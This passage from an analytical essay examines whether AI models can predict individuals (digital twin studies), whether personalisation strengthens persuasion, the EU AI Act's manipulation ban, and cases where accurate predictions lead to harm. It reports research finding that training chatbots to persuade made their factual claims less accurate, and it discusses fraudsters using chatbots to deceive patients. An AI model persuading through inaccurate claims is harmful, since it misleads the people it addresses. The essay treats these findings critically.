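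A sender with no model of individuals can still use the message that works best on average. For Ana and Ben, this is the offer to discuss side effects, which raises the chance of returning by an average of 9.5 points. Choosing the best message for each of them raises it by an average of 13 points. Predicting individuals therefore adds 3.5 points, if the predictions are right.

### How well can a model predict one person?

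*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues at Columbia University, 2025) compared real people with their digital twins in 19 new studies. The 1,784 participants came from an American research panel and had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave each person's answers to the language model GPT-4.1 and asked it to respond to the new studies as that person would. They preregistered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026.

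Peng and colleagues defined accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, divided by the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. A correlation near 0 means the twins hardly help to tell people apart, and the maximum is 1.

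| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The detailed answers barely improved accuracy. The difference between the full twins and those built from demographic facts could easily be chance, and the full twins were just 0.014 more accurate than a model given no information about the person. Random answers already score 0.629, so an accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 better than random answering.

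Personal data helped more with the correlations. Peng and colleagues explain how correlations can improve without a gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

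A manipulator may only need to rank people roughly in the right order. If answers and predictions both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.197 means that about 64% of the people ranked in the top tenth are actually above average. The figure would be 60% with demographics alone and 50% if he picked people at random. An advantage of this size is useful to someone who sends a million messages, but he learns very little from it about any one person, such as Ana.

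Choosing a message is also harder than predicting answers, because it requires predicting how much a message will change a person's response. In an earlier test, twins of the same panel reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the human participants. In the new studies, the twins were too rational to be much help to someone looking for weaknesses in a person's reasoning. For example, they did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. They showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training text described the famous result.

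Much of the personal data seems to have had little influence on the digital twins' answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by 0.132 from the demographic twins' answers and by 0.252 from the real people's. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the press release, describes the twins as answering like an average woman rather than an individual one.

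Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't do much better, and the best correlation in any version was 0.232. The data may be part of the problem. Peng and colleagues gave a conventional prediction program the 500 earlier answers and trained it on up to 650 people's answers to each new question, but its correlation still stayed below 0.29.

The type of language model may matter too. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study of experiments with about 208,000 participants. Base models, which developers train only to predict text, predicted people's answers better than the assistants built from them. Twins built on assistants may therefore understate how accurate twins can be. However, Peng and colleagues found that Centaur, a model other researchers had trained specifically on human experiments, did worse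 than GPT-4.1.

These results differ sharply from those of Park and colleagues, whose interview-based agents scored 85%. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* also gives correlations of 80% for personality tests and 66% for economic games. But Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that people prefer a pay rise to a pay cut, as almost everyone does, without any information about the individual. The 85% is also measured relative to how consistently people answer the same questions themselves. The Columbia twins had scored 88% on a measure of this kind in their earlier test, so a model can score highly and still be poor at telling people apart. Two-hour interviews may still reveal things that questionnaires miss, but outsiders can't easily check because the interview data are not public.

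In November 2026 the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, a model that builds psychological profiles from material such as interviews, emails and calls, and simulates how someone might respond in different situations. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) reports that the company claims 90% predictive accuracy and says it checked this against established psychological assessments and participants' later behaviour. The article argues that a convincing test would define the behaviour in advance, use people new to the model and show where the model fails.

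An accuracy of 90% means little unless we know how common the predicted behaviour is. At the clinic, a program that predicts every patient will continue is right 90% of the time but finds nobody who needs a call. The clinic's actual model, which identifies 80% of those who will stop, is right 89% of the time. Research on language also gives reason for caution. MoveTheNeedle.news cites a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people in which the kinds of words they used explained about 5% of the variation in their self-reported personality traits. This equals a correlation of about 0.22, close to the Columbia result.

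Average responses are easier to predict. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* describes a *Nature* study in which GPT-4 simulated 70 American survey experiments involving more than 119,000 people. Its predictions matched the real results fairly closely, although it overestimated the effects about twofold and was much less accurate for 15 large studies with field experiments. If a simulation doubles every effect, the most effective message still ranks first. Such a simulation could therefore help a sender find the message that works best on average without data about any individual.

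### Does knowing the person make persuasion stronger?

Early evidence that predicting people's personalities makes it easier to persuade them came from advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used Facebook Likes to match adverts to people's personalities. In campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people, matched adverts drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that people were not randomly assigned to the adverts. Facebook's software shows each advert to the users it predicts will respond, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the wording they saw.

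Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the message formula in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They measured how different kinds of people responded to a set of political adverts, used the results to choose an advert for each new person, and compared this strategy with simpler ones in randomised experiments. When all the adverts concerned the same policy, choosing by person outperformed the simpler strategies by an average of 70% or more. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies they studied, and using more than one fact about each person brought no detectable further benefit.

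Studies of conversations with AI have produced conflicting results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents of each kind received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the pairings that were not tied. The odds that a participant would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without the facts they were 21% higher, a difference that could have been chance. The confidence interval around the 81% ran from 26% to 161%, so the study only roughly shows how much the personal facts mattered.

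*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Giving a model information about the participant made it only slightly more persuasive, shifting attitudes by less than one extra percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The successful methods worked largely by getting the model to make more factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate.

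If persuasion works without a good model of the individual, keeping personal data private protects people less than it seems to. Ana could hide every record about herself and still encounter a chatbot that argues well for the fake treatment. Limits on profiling would not restrict the methods that had the largest effects in the 2025 experiments. Rules on false claims, or on training systems to persuade, would be more relevant.

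Personal prediction may still help manipulators in ways the experiments didn't test. A system that has no prior information about Ana can ask what worries her and respond to her answer. The models that received no personal information in the 2025 experiments could do the same, so the small effect of personalisation shows only what information supplied in advance adds. A sender can also use predictions to choose whom to contact, as the fraudster does with the clinic's list. An experiment in which everyone receives a message doesn't measure that benefit.

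### Models built without a person's knowledge

Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model of a person's thinking built without their knowledge or meaningful consent. The data could come from workplace monitoring, platform logs, data brokers or people who know the person. An employer might use a shadow twin to predict whether a worker will support a union, and a platform might use one to find when a user is most vulnerable to a message.

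Bonagiri and colleagues start from dual use: the prediction that helps a therapist avoid shaming a patient could help a platform choose the message that exploits her most effectively. Greater accuracy makes the model more useful to both the therapist and the platform, so a developer can't show that it is safe by showing that it is accurate. Existing rules on data, automated decisions and autonomous software may also apply too late or not at all. For example, a political campaign can test arguments on a model of a voter without making any legally significant decision about her. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that the capacity to intervene should trigger oversight, whatever the model's accuracy.

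They would treat a twin as high-risk if, for example, an institution uses it about a person, it can shape her beliefs or choices, or she has not meaningfully consented. They propose ten requirements for such systems:

- separate consent for collecting data, modelling the person, simulating her responses, intervening, acting in her name, sharing the model and reusing it
- technical and contractual barriers against using the model for a new purpose without review
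- tests of whether the model measures what its developers claim, is calibrated, works for different groups and stays valid over time
- logs of the data, model version, human approvals and use of the outputs
- labels on messages and decisions that a twin produced or substantially shaped
- a procedure for disputing inferences, simulations and actions
- a way to pause, restrict or retire the model
- independent review of institutional simulations and of high-stakes actions in a person's name
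- access to socially important benefits, with a real option to refuse
- limits on institutions' use of powerful twins at scale, in areas such as employment and politics

The Columbia results support part of this argument. An organisation can act on a twin that predicts the person badly, and a rule that applied only above some level of accuracy might have exempted the Columbia twins. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, who may find it harder to dispute a wrong profile.

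But the same results weaken the case for singling out twins. The Columbia volunteers each answered more than 500 questions, and their twins were no more accurate than those built from 14 demographic facts. Someone who builds a shadow twin from scattered data would often have less to work with, although records of past behaviour might be more informative than questionnaires. If the twin does little better than demographics, his influence over Ana comes mainly from his ability to send her a persuasive message, which an advertiser with no model of her can also do. A trigger based on the capacity to intervene would therefore, taken literally, cover most advertising, while one that applied only to twins would not cover a generally persuasive chatbot.

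A regulator could limit the rule to senders that can test messages on large numbers of people and keep the ones that work. A platform that does this measures the gain from each message directly, so it doesn't need to simulate anyone's mind.

The requirements would also restrain some users much more than others. A clinic would probably keep logs and ask for consent, but a fraudster would do neither. Ana can't ask anyone to retire a shadow twin that she doesn't know exists. Validity tests could help a manipulator by showing him which models of people's weaknesses to trust. Reviewers would have to examine what an organisation intends to do with a model as well as how well it works, and Bonagiri and colleagues include both in their proposal for independent review.

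### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans anyone from placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
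- They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. To be banned, a system must also materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm, but it doesn't have to use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Fines under either provision can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

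A fraudster whose chatbot deceives Ana into replacing her medicine with a fake would probably meet every condition in Article 5(1)(a). A clinic that times its messages for when she is tired probably would not, because returning to treatment is unlikely to cause her significant harm. A shop that uses the same timing to make her overpay by €5 would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason. Both the clinic and the shop manipulate her under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, so the ban covers much less than the definition does.

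The list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) is also short, covering only age, disability and social or economic situation. If a model predicted that Ana would agree to almost anything after an argument with her sister, a regulator would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) to act against someone who exploited this. The Act separately bans emotion recognition from biometric data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that the European Commission's guidelines exclude emotions read from written text alone. An employer who analyses interview transcripts would therefore fall outside that ban, though the Act's rules for high-risk hiring tools will apply from December 2027.

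Neither Article 5(1)(a) nor Article 5(1)(b) requires the system to be accurate or to use personal data, so both can cover a chatbot that tells everyone the same lies. That scope fits the evidence from the persuasion trials better than a rule about twins would. But Bonagiri and colleagues want the builder of a shadow twin to notify someone and submit the model for review before using it, and neither provision requires this.

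The hardest condition to prove may be that the person would have decided differently without the message. Nobody can observe this for a single person, because she either received the message or didn't. The message formula estimates the message's effect on her decision, and a sender who tests messages on random groups measures the average effect. The sender's own test results could therefore be a regulator's best evidence.

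## Accurate predictions that lead to harmful interventions

The fraudster harms Ana on purpose, but a doctor who wants to help her can also do harm with a correct prediction. This is because the doctor can know how likely an outcome is without knowing what an action would change. Old data may hide the effect of the treatment that earlier patients received. The action may not help the highest-risk patients most, or it may cause the predicted outcome.

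### Past treatment hidden in the data

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. But another method, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

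Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the asthmatic patients in the data died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. The prediction of low risk was therefore correct for patients who would receive intensive care. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that kept their risk low.

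Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care and 20% would die if sent home. The model predicts a 5% risk for them, and any test on hospital records confirms it because the patients in those records also went to intensive care. To decide whether to send a patient home, the hospital needs the 20% figure, which is P(death | asthma, do(send home)), but its records contain almost no asthmatic patients who were sent home.

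No patient came to harm, because the project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't interpret the networks to find out what else needed correcting. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who may also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could simply change the weight on asthma.

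Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data from 14,199 of the project's patients. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The model was at least as accurate as random forests, a method whose results are hard to read, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846.

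The explanation of the asthma pattern is less certain than most retellings suggest. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the doctors said these patients "probably" went straight to hospital or even intensive care. They also thought people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. If early arrival explains part of the pattern, intensive care explains less of it. The model can't separate the two effects, which a hospital would need to do before sending anyone home.

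Past treatment can also make a risk look too high. Liu and colleagues cite "zombie predictions", which come from models trained on data that predate a reform. If a court starts offering services that help defendants stay out of trouble before trial, a model trained on older cases will overestimate their risk. A judge who relies on it may then jail people who would have stayed out of trouble with the new services.

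### High risk and high benefit

Even if the clinic knew exactly how likely each patient was to stop treatment without a call, it could phone the wrong people. Suppose the nurse has time for 500 calls and can choose patients from two groups.

| | Stop if not phoned | Stop if phoned | Patients kept by 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 patients who are moving away | 60% | 58% | 10 |
| 500 patients troubled by side effects | 30% | 15% | 75 |

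A list ranked by risk puts the patients who are moving first. By phoning them, the nurse keeps 10 in treatment, when she could have kept 75 by phoning the others. A more accurate risk model would only make her more likely to phone the wrong group. She needs the difference between the two columns of percentages, the same kind of quantity as the gain from a message.

Liu and colleagues formally distinguish two ways of choosing who receives an intervention. One selects people whose risk without it exceeds a threshold, and the other selects people for whom its estimated effect exceeds a threshold. Both select the same people if those at highest risk also benefit most, but that needs checking. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Black and colleagues of an American programme that required some unemployed people to attend employment services and training. Officials scored claimants on how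 long they were likely to draw benefits and selected those with high scores. Black and colleagues built a better prediction model than earlier ones, but found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

In Cook County, which includes Chicago, supervised release before trial involves electronic monitoring. The county used a risk score to recommend which defendants should have supervised release. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision was slightly better at preventing missed court dates among higher-risk defendants, but that its average effect was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants. A single risk threshold therefore puts some people under surveillance that does little to bring them to court. Supervision can also lead to new offences, because defendants may break its conditions. Liu and colleagues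 consider these estimates too limited to settle policy.

Choosing whom to help based on risk is sometimes reasonable. An institution may believe that it owes most to the people who are worst off, even if its help does less for them. Risk is also easier to estimate than the effect of an intervention, and effect estimates help only if someone uses them. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers received suggestions for the job programme with the best estimated effect for each person, and largely ignored them.

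### When treatment decisions make a prediction come true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and reserves radiotherapy for the others. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those it would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

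A model can look better because of the harm it leads to, as an invented example shows. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. With treatment, 40% of A and 80% of B survive. Without it, 10% of A survive. A hospital that treats everyone trains a model, which correctly gives A the poorer odds. The doctors conclude that treating A is futile and stop. Survival in A then falls to 10%, so the model appears better at distinguishing patients who will survive from those who will die.

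| | Survivors in A | Deaths in A | Survivors in B | Deaths in B | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 400 | 600 | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| Hospital treats only B | 100 | 900 | 800 | 200 | 1,100 |

The model gives everyone in B better odds than everyone in A. So if we pick a random survivor and a random patient who died, the model ranks them correctly when the survivor is from B and the other patient is from A. If both are from the same group, their scores tie, and the AUC again counts the tie as half.

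| | Right order | Tied | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 800/1,200 × 600/800 = 0.500 | 400/1,200 × 600/800 + 800/1,200 × 200/800 = 0.417 | 0.500 + 0.417/2 ≈ 0.71 |
| Hospital treats only B | 800/900 × 900/1,100 = 0.727 | 100/900 × 900/1,100 + 800/900 × 200/1,100 = 0.253 | 0.727 + 0.253/2 ≈ 0.85 |

The new policy causes 300 more patient deaths, which raise the AUC by widening the gap between the groups. If the hospital monitored only the AUC, it would conclude that the model was working better.

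A second hypothetical hospital used to treat nobody, and 70% of B survived without treatment. It builds a model and starts treating B. Deaths fall from 1,200 to 1,100, and the AUC rises from 0.81 to 0.85. From then on, the two hospitals have identical records, with 100 survivors in A and 800 in B. Nobody could tell from those records that the model led to 300 more deaths in the first hospital and 100 fewer in the second, because its effect depends on whom each hospital treated before.

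Even the second hospital could do better. If it has only 1,000 courses of treatment, giving them to group A would save 300 lives instead of 100. Its model correctly predicts who is likely to survive, but treatment makes more difference to group A, whose patients are less likely to survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and now decide by a single yes-or-no feature. If doctors treat the patients with good predicted outcomes, and the treatment helps everyone, the AUC never falls. The new policy is harmful if it takes an effective treatment away from a group or gives a group a damaging one. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on the original data, so even excellent test results don't rule out harm.

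Helping people at high risk can instead make a predictive system look less accurate. Suppose the clinic phones all 1,700 flagged patients, and the calls halve the number who stop treatment, from 800 to 400. The share of flagged patients who stop then falls from 47% to 24%, and the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.76. A manager who looked only at these accuracy figures might scrap a system that had helped keep 400 people in treatment.

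Calibration is more informative in the two-group example. The first hospital's model predicts that 40% of group A will survive, but only 10% now do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after doctors start using it only if they change no one's treatment, or change it only where treatment makes no difference. Perfect calibration both before and after doctors start using the model would therefore mean that it was useless for these decisions.

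A policy that saves lives also makes the old predictions wrong, so poor calibration alone does not show harm. Fewer patients in A survive than the model predicted, which suggests harm, but a change in the mix of patients could have the same effect. Retraining the model on recent data, the usual remedy for poor calibration, would make things worse here. The new model would be well calibrated, but it would give patients in A a 10% chance of survival, which would seem to confirm that treating them is futile.

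Doctors do sometimes reserve treatment for patients with good prospects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, meant partly to spare patients with poor prospects treatment that doctors expect to be futile. In simulations, they found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. These results show that the problem can occur without unusual conditions, but they don't show how many real models cause it.

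### Testing alerts on patients

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested whether patients benefit when software gives their doctors correct information. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss. The software detects it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, so it identifies existing injuries rather than forecasting future ones. The trial included 6,030 adult patients at six hospitals, four of them teaching hospitals, according to its data page, *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020). The software randomly assigned each patient to usual care or to a pop-up alert for the people treating them.

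The alerts did not help overall. According to the NHS's summary of the trial, 21.3% of patients in the alert group died, needed dialysis or had a worsening kidney injury within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those under usual care. The relative risk was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13, so a modest benefit and a modest harm are both possible.

In the two non-teaching hospitals, however, Physician's Weekly reports that 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. These hospitals treated 765 of the patients, so roughly 60 died with alerts and 33 without. If alerts made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. That is strong evidence for a single comparison, but researchers who compare many subgroups are more likely to find a gap by chance in one of them. Two hospitals are also too few to show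 that the lack of teaching explains the gap.

The cause is also unclear. NEJM Journal Watch notes that doctors ordered intravenous fluids and urine tests more often after alerts. Too much fluid can harm some patients, but Wilson told Medical Xpress that there was no "one clear culprit" (*Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021). The result is a good reason to investigate similar alerts in smaller hospitals, but it can't be used to reliably estimate how many patients they would kill.

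According to *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs*, a later analysis of the trial, the researchers did not need consent from patients, partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare.

Other studies of kidney alerts are mixed. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with fewer injuries that worsened and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a randomised trial with 2,208 patients, found that alerts changed care but not outcomes. It also notes that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies had reported better patient outcomes, while randomised trials were less favourable. Hospitals often improve several things at once, and without randomisation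 the effects of the other improvements can be mistaken for effects of the alert.

Some patients may benefit even when the average patient doesn't. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of kidney alerts, describes an earlier trial with 2,393 patients that found no overall difference. A second analysis estimated how much each patient would gain from an alert. The most promising candidates were patients whose kidney injuries developed more slowly, including older patients and women. A hospital could test this by sending alerts only for these patients.

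Early warnings have helped in other settings. In 2025, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues published a trial of CONCERN, a system that uses patterns in nurses' records to estimate which hospital patients are deteriorating. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or continue as usual, and followed more than 60,000 hospital stays. Patients in units with CONCERN had about a 36% lower risk of death. They also had about a 25% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which may partly explain why more of them survived.

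Liu and colleagues report another success, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The students received advice as well as predictions, so the trial doesn't show that the predictions were responsible. By contrast, an observational study of an early-warning system for school dropouts in Wisconsin suggested that it had little or no effect.

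### The sheriff's list in Pasco County

An institution can also respond to a prediction in a way that would be wrong even if the prediction were correct. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used a simple scoring program to list "prolific offenders" whom it expected to commit more crimes. J. Justin Wilson writes in *Case Closed* (2024) that many of them were under 18. Deputies repeatedly visited them and their families, looking for violations such as long grass, missing house numbers and unvaccinated pets. The *Tampa Bay Times* counted more than 12,500 such checks.

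One deputy wrote in an email that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison." Another said in his annual review that he had helped get people evicted from 13 addresses, and his supervisor praised him. *Case Closed* comes from the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represented residents suing the sheriff, so it is partisan. But these statements come from the sheriff's own staff, and Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that body camera footage also supported the claims of harassment.

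The programme also covered schoolchildren. Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students* reports that it flagged students as "at risk" if they got one D grade in a semester, had three or four absences in a quarter, or had been the victim of a "personal crime". A school could use the same facts to offer a child tutoring or counselling.

A spokeswoman for the sheriff's office said in 2022 that the approach connected former offenders with resources and had reduced crime. In December 2024, just before trial, the office settled for $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. It agreed that the checks had violated the residents' constitutional rights because deputies had gone beyond what any visitor may do at a private home, interfered with family relationships and restricted people's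 liberty without due process. The sheriff also promised never to resume the programme.

We can learn little from the case about how accurate the list was. Some people on it probably would have committed further crimes, but that gave deputies no reason to cite their parents for long grass. The visits may also have made the list look more accurate than it was, because deputies who look for violations will find some, and each citation makes a family look more troublesome in police records.

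### The argument against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that such problems justify distrust of a whole class of systems. They define predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person accordingly. A model that predicts which defendants will be arrested again, and so whom to jail before trial, fits the definition. A forecast of road traffic doesn't, because it isn't about an individual. Their argument runs as follows:

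1. Developers and institutions justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient. A system that does not live up to these claims is not legitimate.
2. Seven recurring flaws undermine the claims.
3. The flaws come from steps that every developer must take, such as choosing an outcome to predict and collecting past data. Engineering can't remove them without giving up what makes the approach attractive.
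4. Eight important systems, used in areas such as criminal justice, hiring, lending and health care, all show at least partial evidence of all seven flaws.
5. New systems will probably have the same flaws. Developers should therefore have to justify a system before using it, so that critics don't have to prove each one harmful.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the seven flaws with examples like these:

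| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | High bail, set because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, can make reoffending more likely |
| The model predicts a stand-in for the outcome that matters | Developers use arrests to measure crime, although police arrest some groups more readily |
| The training data don't match the people the system is used on | In some places that use one pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
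| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, has 137 inputs but is hardly more accurate than a formula with two |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated model can't wrongly flag the same share of both |
| People can't effectively challenge a decision | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
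| People change their behaviour to suit the system | A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own |

The evidence from the eight systems is weaker than the full table suggests. Wang and colleagues chose them from 47 candidates because they were consequential, widespread and well documented, so they aren't a random sample. Many entries rest on evidence about a similar system or on Wang and colleagues' own reasoning. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, this is true of all seven flaws. Wang and colleagues reply, fairly, that companies disclose too little for better evidence, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that a flaw is present.

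The argument therefore depends heavily on its third step, that engineering can't remove the flaws. This is convincing for some flaws, since no amount of data will let a developer predict a crime that someone commits on impulse. But a developer can close the gap between prediction and intervention by running experiments. Wang and colleagues accept this, but answer that experiments take years and have to fit the local setting, so a developer who relies on them can no longer promise a cheap product that works anywhere. Their claim, then, is that developers can't fix this flaw cheaply. This objection is strong against a company that sells one model to hundreds of hospitals, but weaker against a hospital willing to run a trial.

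Their conclusion is also milder than the paper's title. They don't object much to a travel agency that predicts who may want a holiday and sends them ads. They demand more justification when a government makes the decision, the consequences are severe, the person has no alternative, or the decision imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity. By these standards, the clinic's phone list needs much less justification than a tool for jailing defendants, even if both models are equally accurate.

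### Compared with what?

Another objection to the first step of the argument is that a system may fall short of its developer's claims and still be better than what it replaces. A judge without a risk score, for example, still has to predict what a defendant will do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that unaided human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that official rules are often crude and untested.

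The best-known evidence for this objection is a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. In their simulation, releasing defendants according to an algorithm's predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. But they had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, and they assumed that judges would follow the algorithm. The simulation suggests that judges make many avoidable mistakes, but it doesn't show what would happen if a court adopted the model.

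Other comparisons favour neither side. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a poor result for an expensive tool. Wang and colleagues also describe alternatives to both machine learning and intuition. Simple formulas that staff can work out by hand often match complex models, and a lottery among qualified applicants may be fairer when nobody can predict who will succeed.

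Researchers also disagree about how often prediction alone is enough. Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that some decisions need no knowledge of cause and effect. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella won't change the weather and its benefit is obvious. They thought many policy problems were like this. Wang and colleagues say they have found none. Liu and colleagues take a position in between, citing a result that prediction is enough if some action helps everyone the institution might select. A friendly reminder from the clinic may come close to meeting this condition, but withdrawing a cancer treatment doesn't.

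The four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* are also among the many who wrote the paper by Liu and colleagues, which proposes a framework for designing and judging these systems. The framework adds the institution's decision, D, to a model that would otherwise only connect facts about a person, X, with an outcome, Y. It covers how a prediction would change D and how D would change Y. It compares the results with those of professional judgement or a simple rule, whichever the institution would use without the model. It also includes the cost of building and running the system, because the institution could spend that money on something else.

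The clinic should therefore compare its model with the nurses' own choice of whom to phone, and with a rule such as phoning everyone who misses a pickup. The rule might do nearly as well. In Wisconsin, researchers found that information about schools and districts could direct help to potential dropouts as effectively as individual risk scores. The clinic should also consider hiring another nurse. Liu and colleagues cite studies, including one of unemployment in Germany, which found that when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually achieves more than improving predictions of who should get it.

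## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Doctors who act on a survival forecast can make it come true, as in the example of the cancer centre that withheld radiotherapy. A published forecast can also come true because enough of the people it concerns read it and react, even if no institution acts on it.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges him a higher interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If drivers hear that a road will be jammed, they may avoid it and leave it clear. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses "performative" for both kinds of forecast.

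### Forecasts that stay correct once people read them

Let f(p) be the probability that an event happens after someone announces that its probability is p. In the notation used for the nurse's calls, f(p) = P(Y | do(announce p)). A forecast p is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people read it and react.

A self-consistent forecast exists if the public's reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the true probability jump. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, proved this in 1954, as Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. They were answering some scholars who had argued that such forecasts were impossible because the public would always react and spoil them. For a single probability, the reason is easy to see on a graph. A continuous curve from the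 left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the announced probability p equals the resulting true probability f(p).

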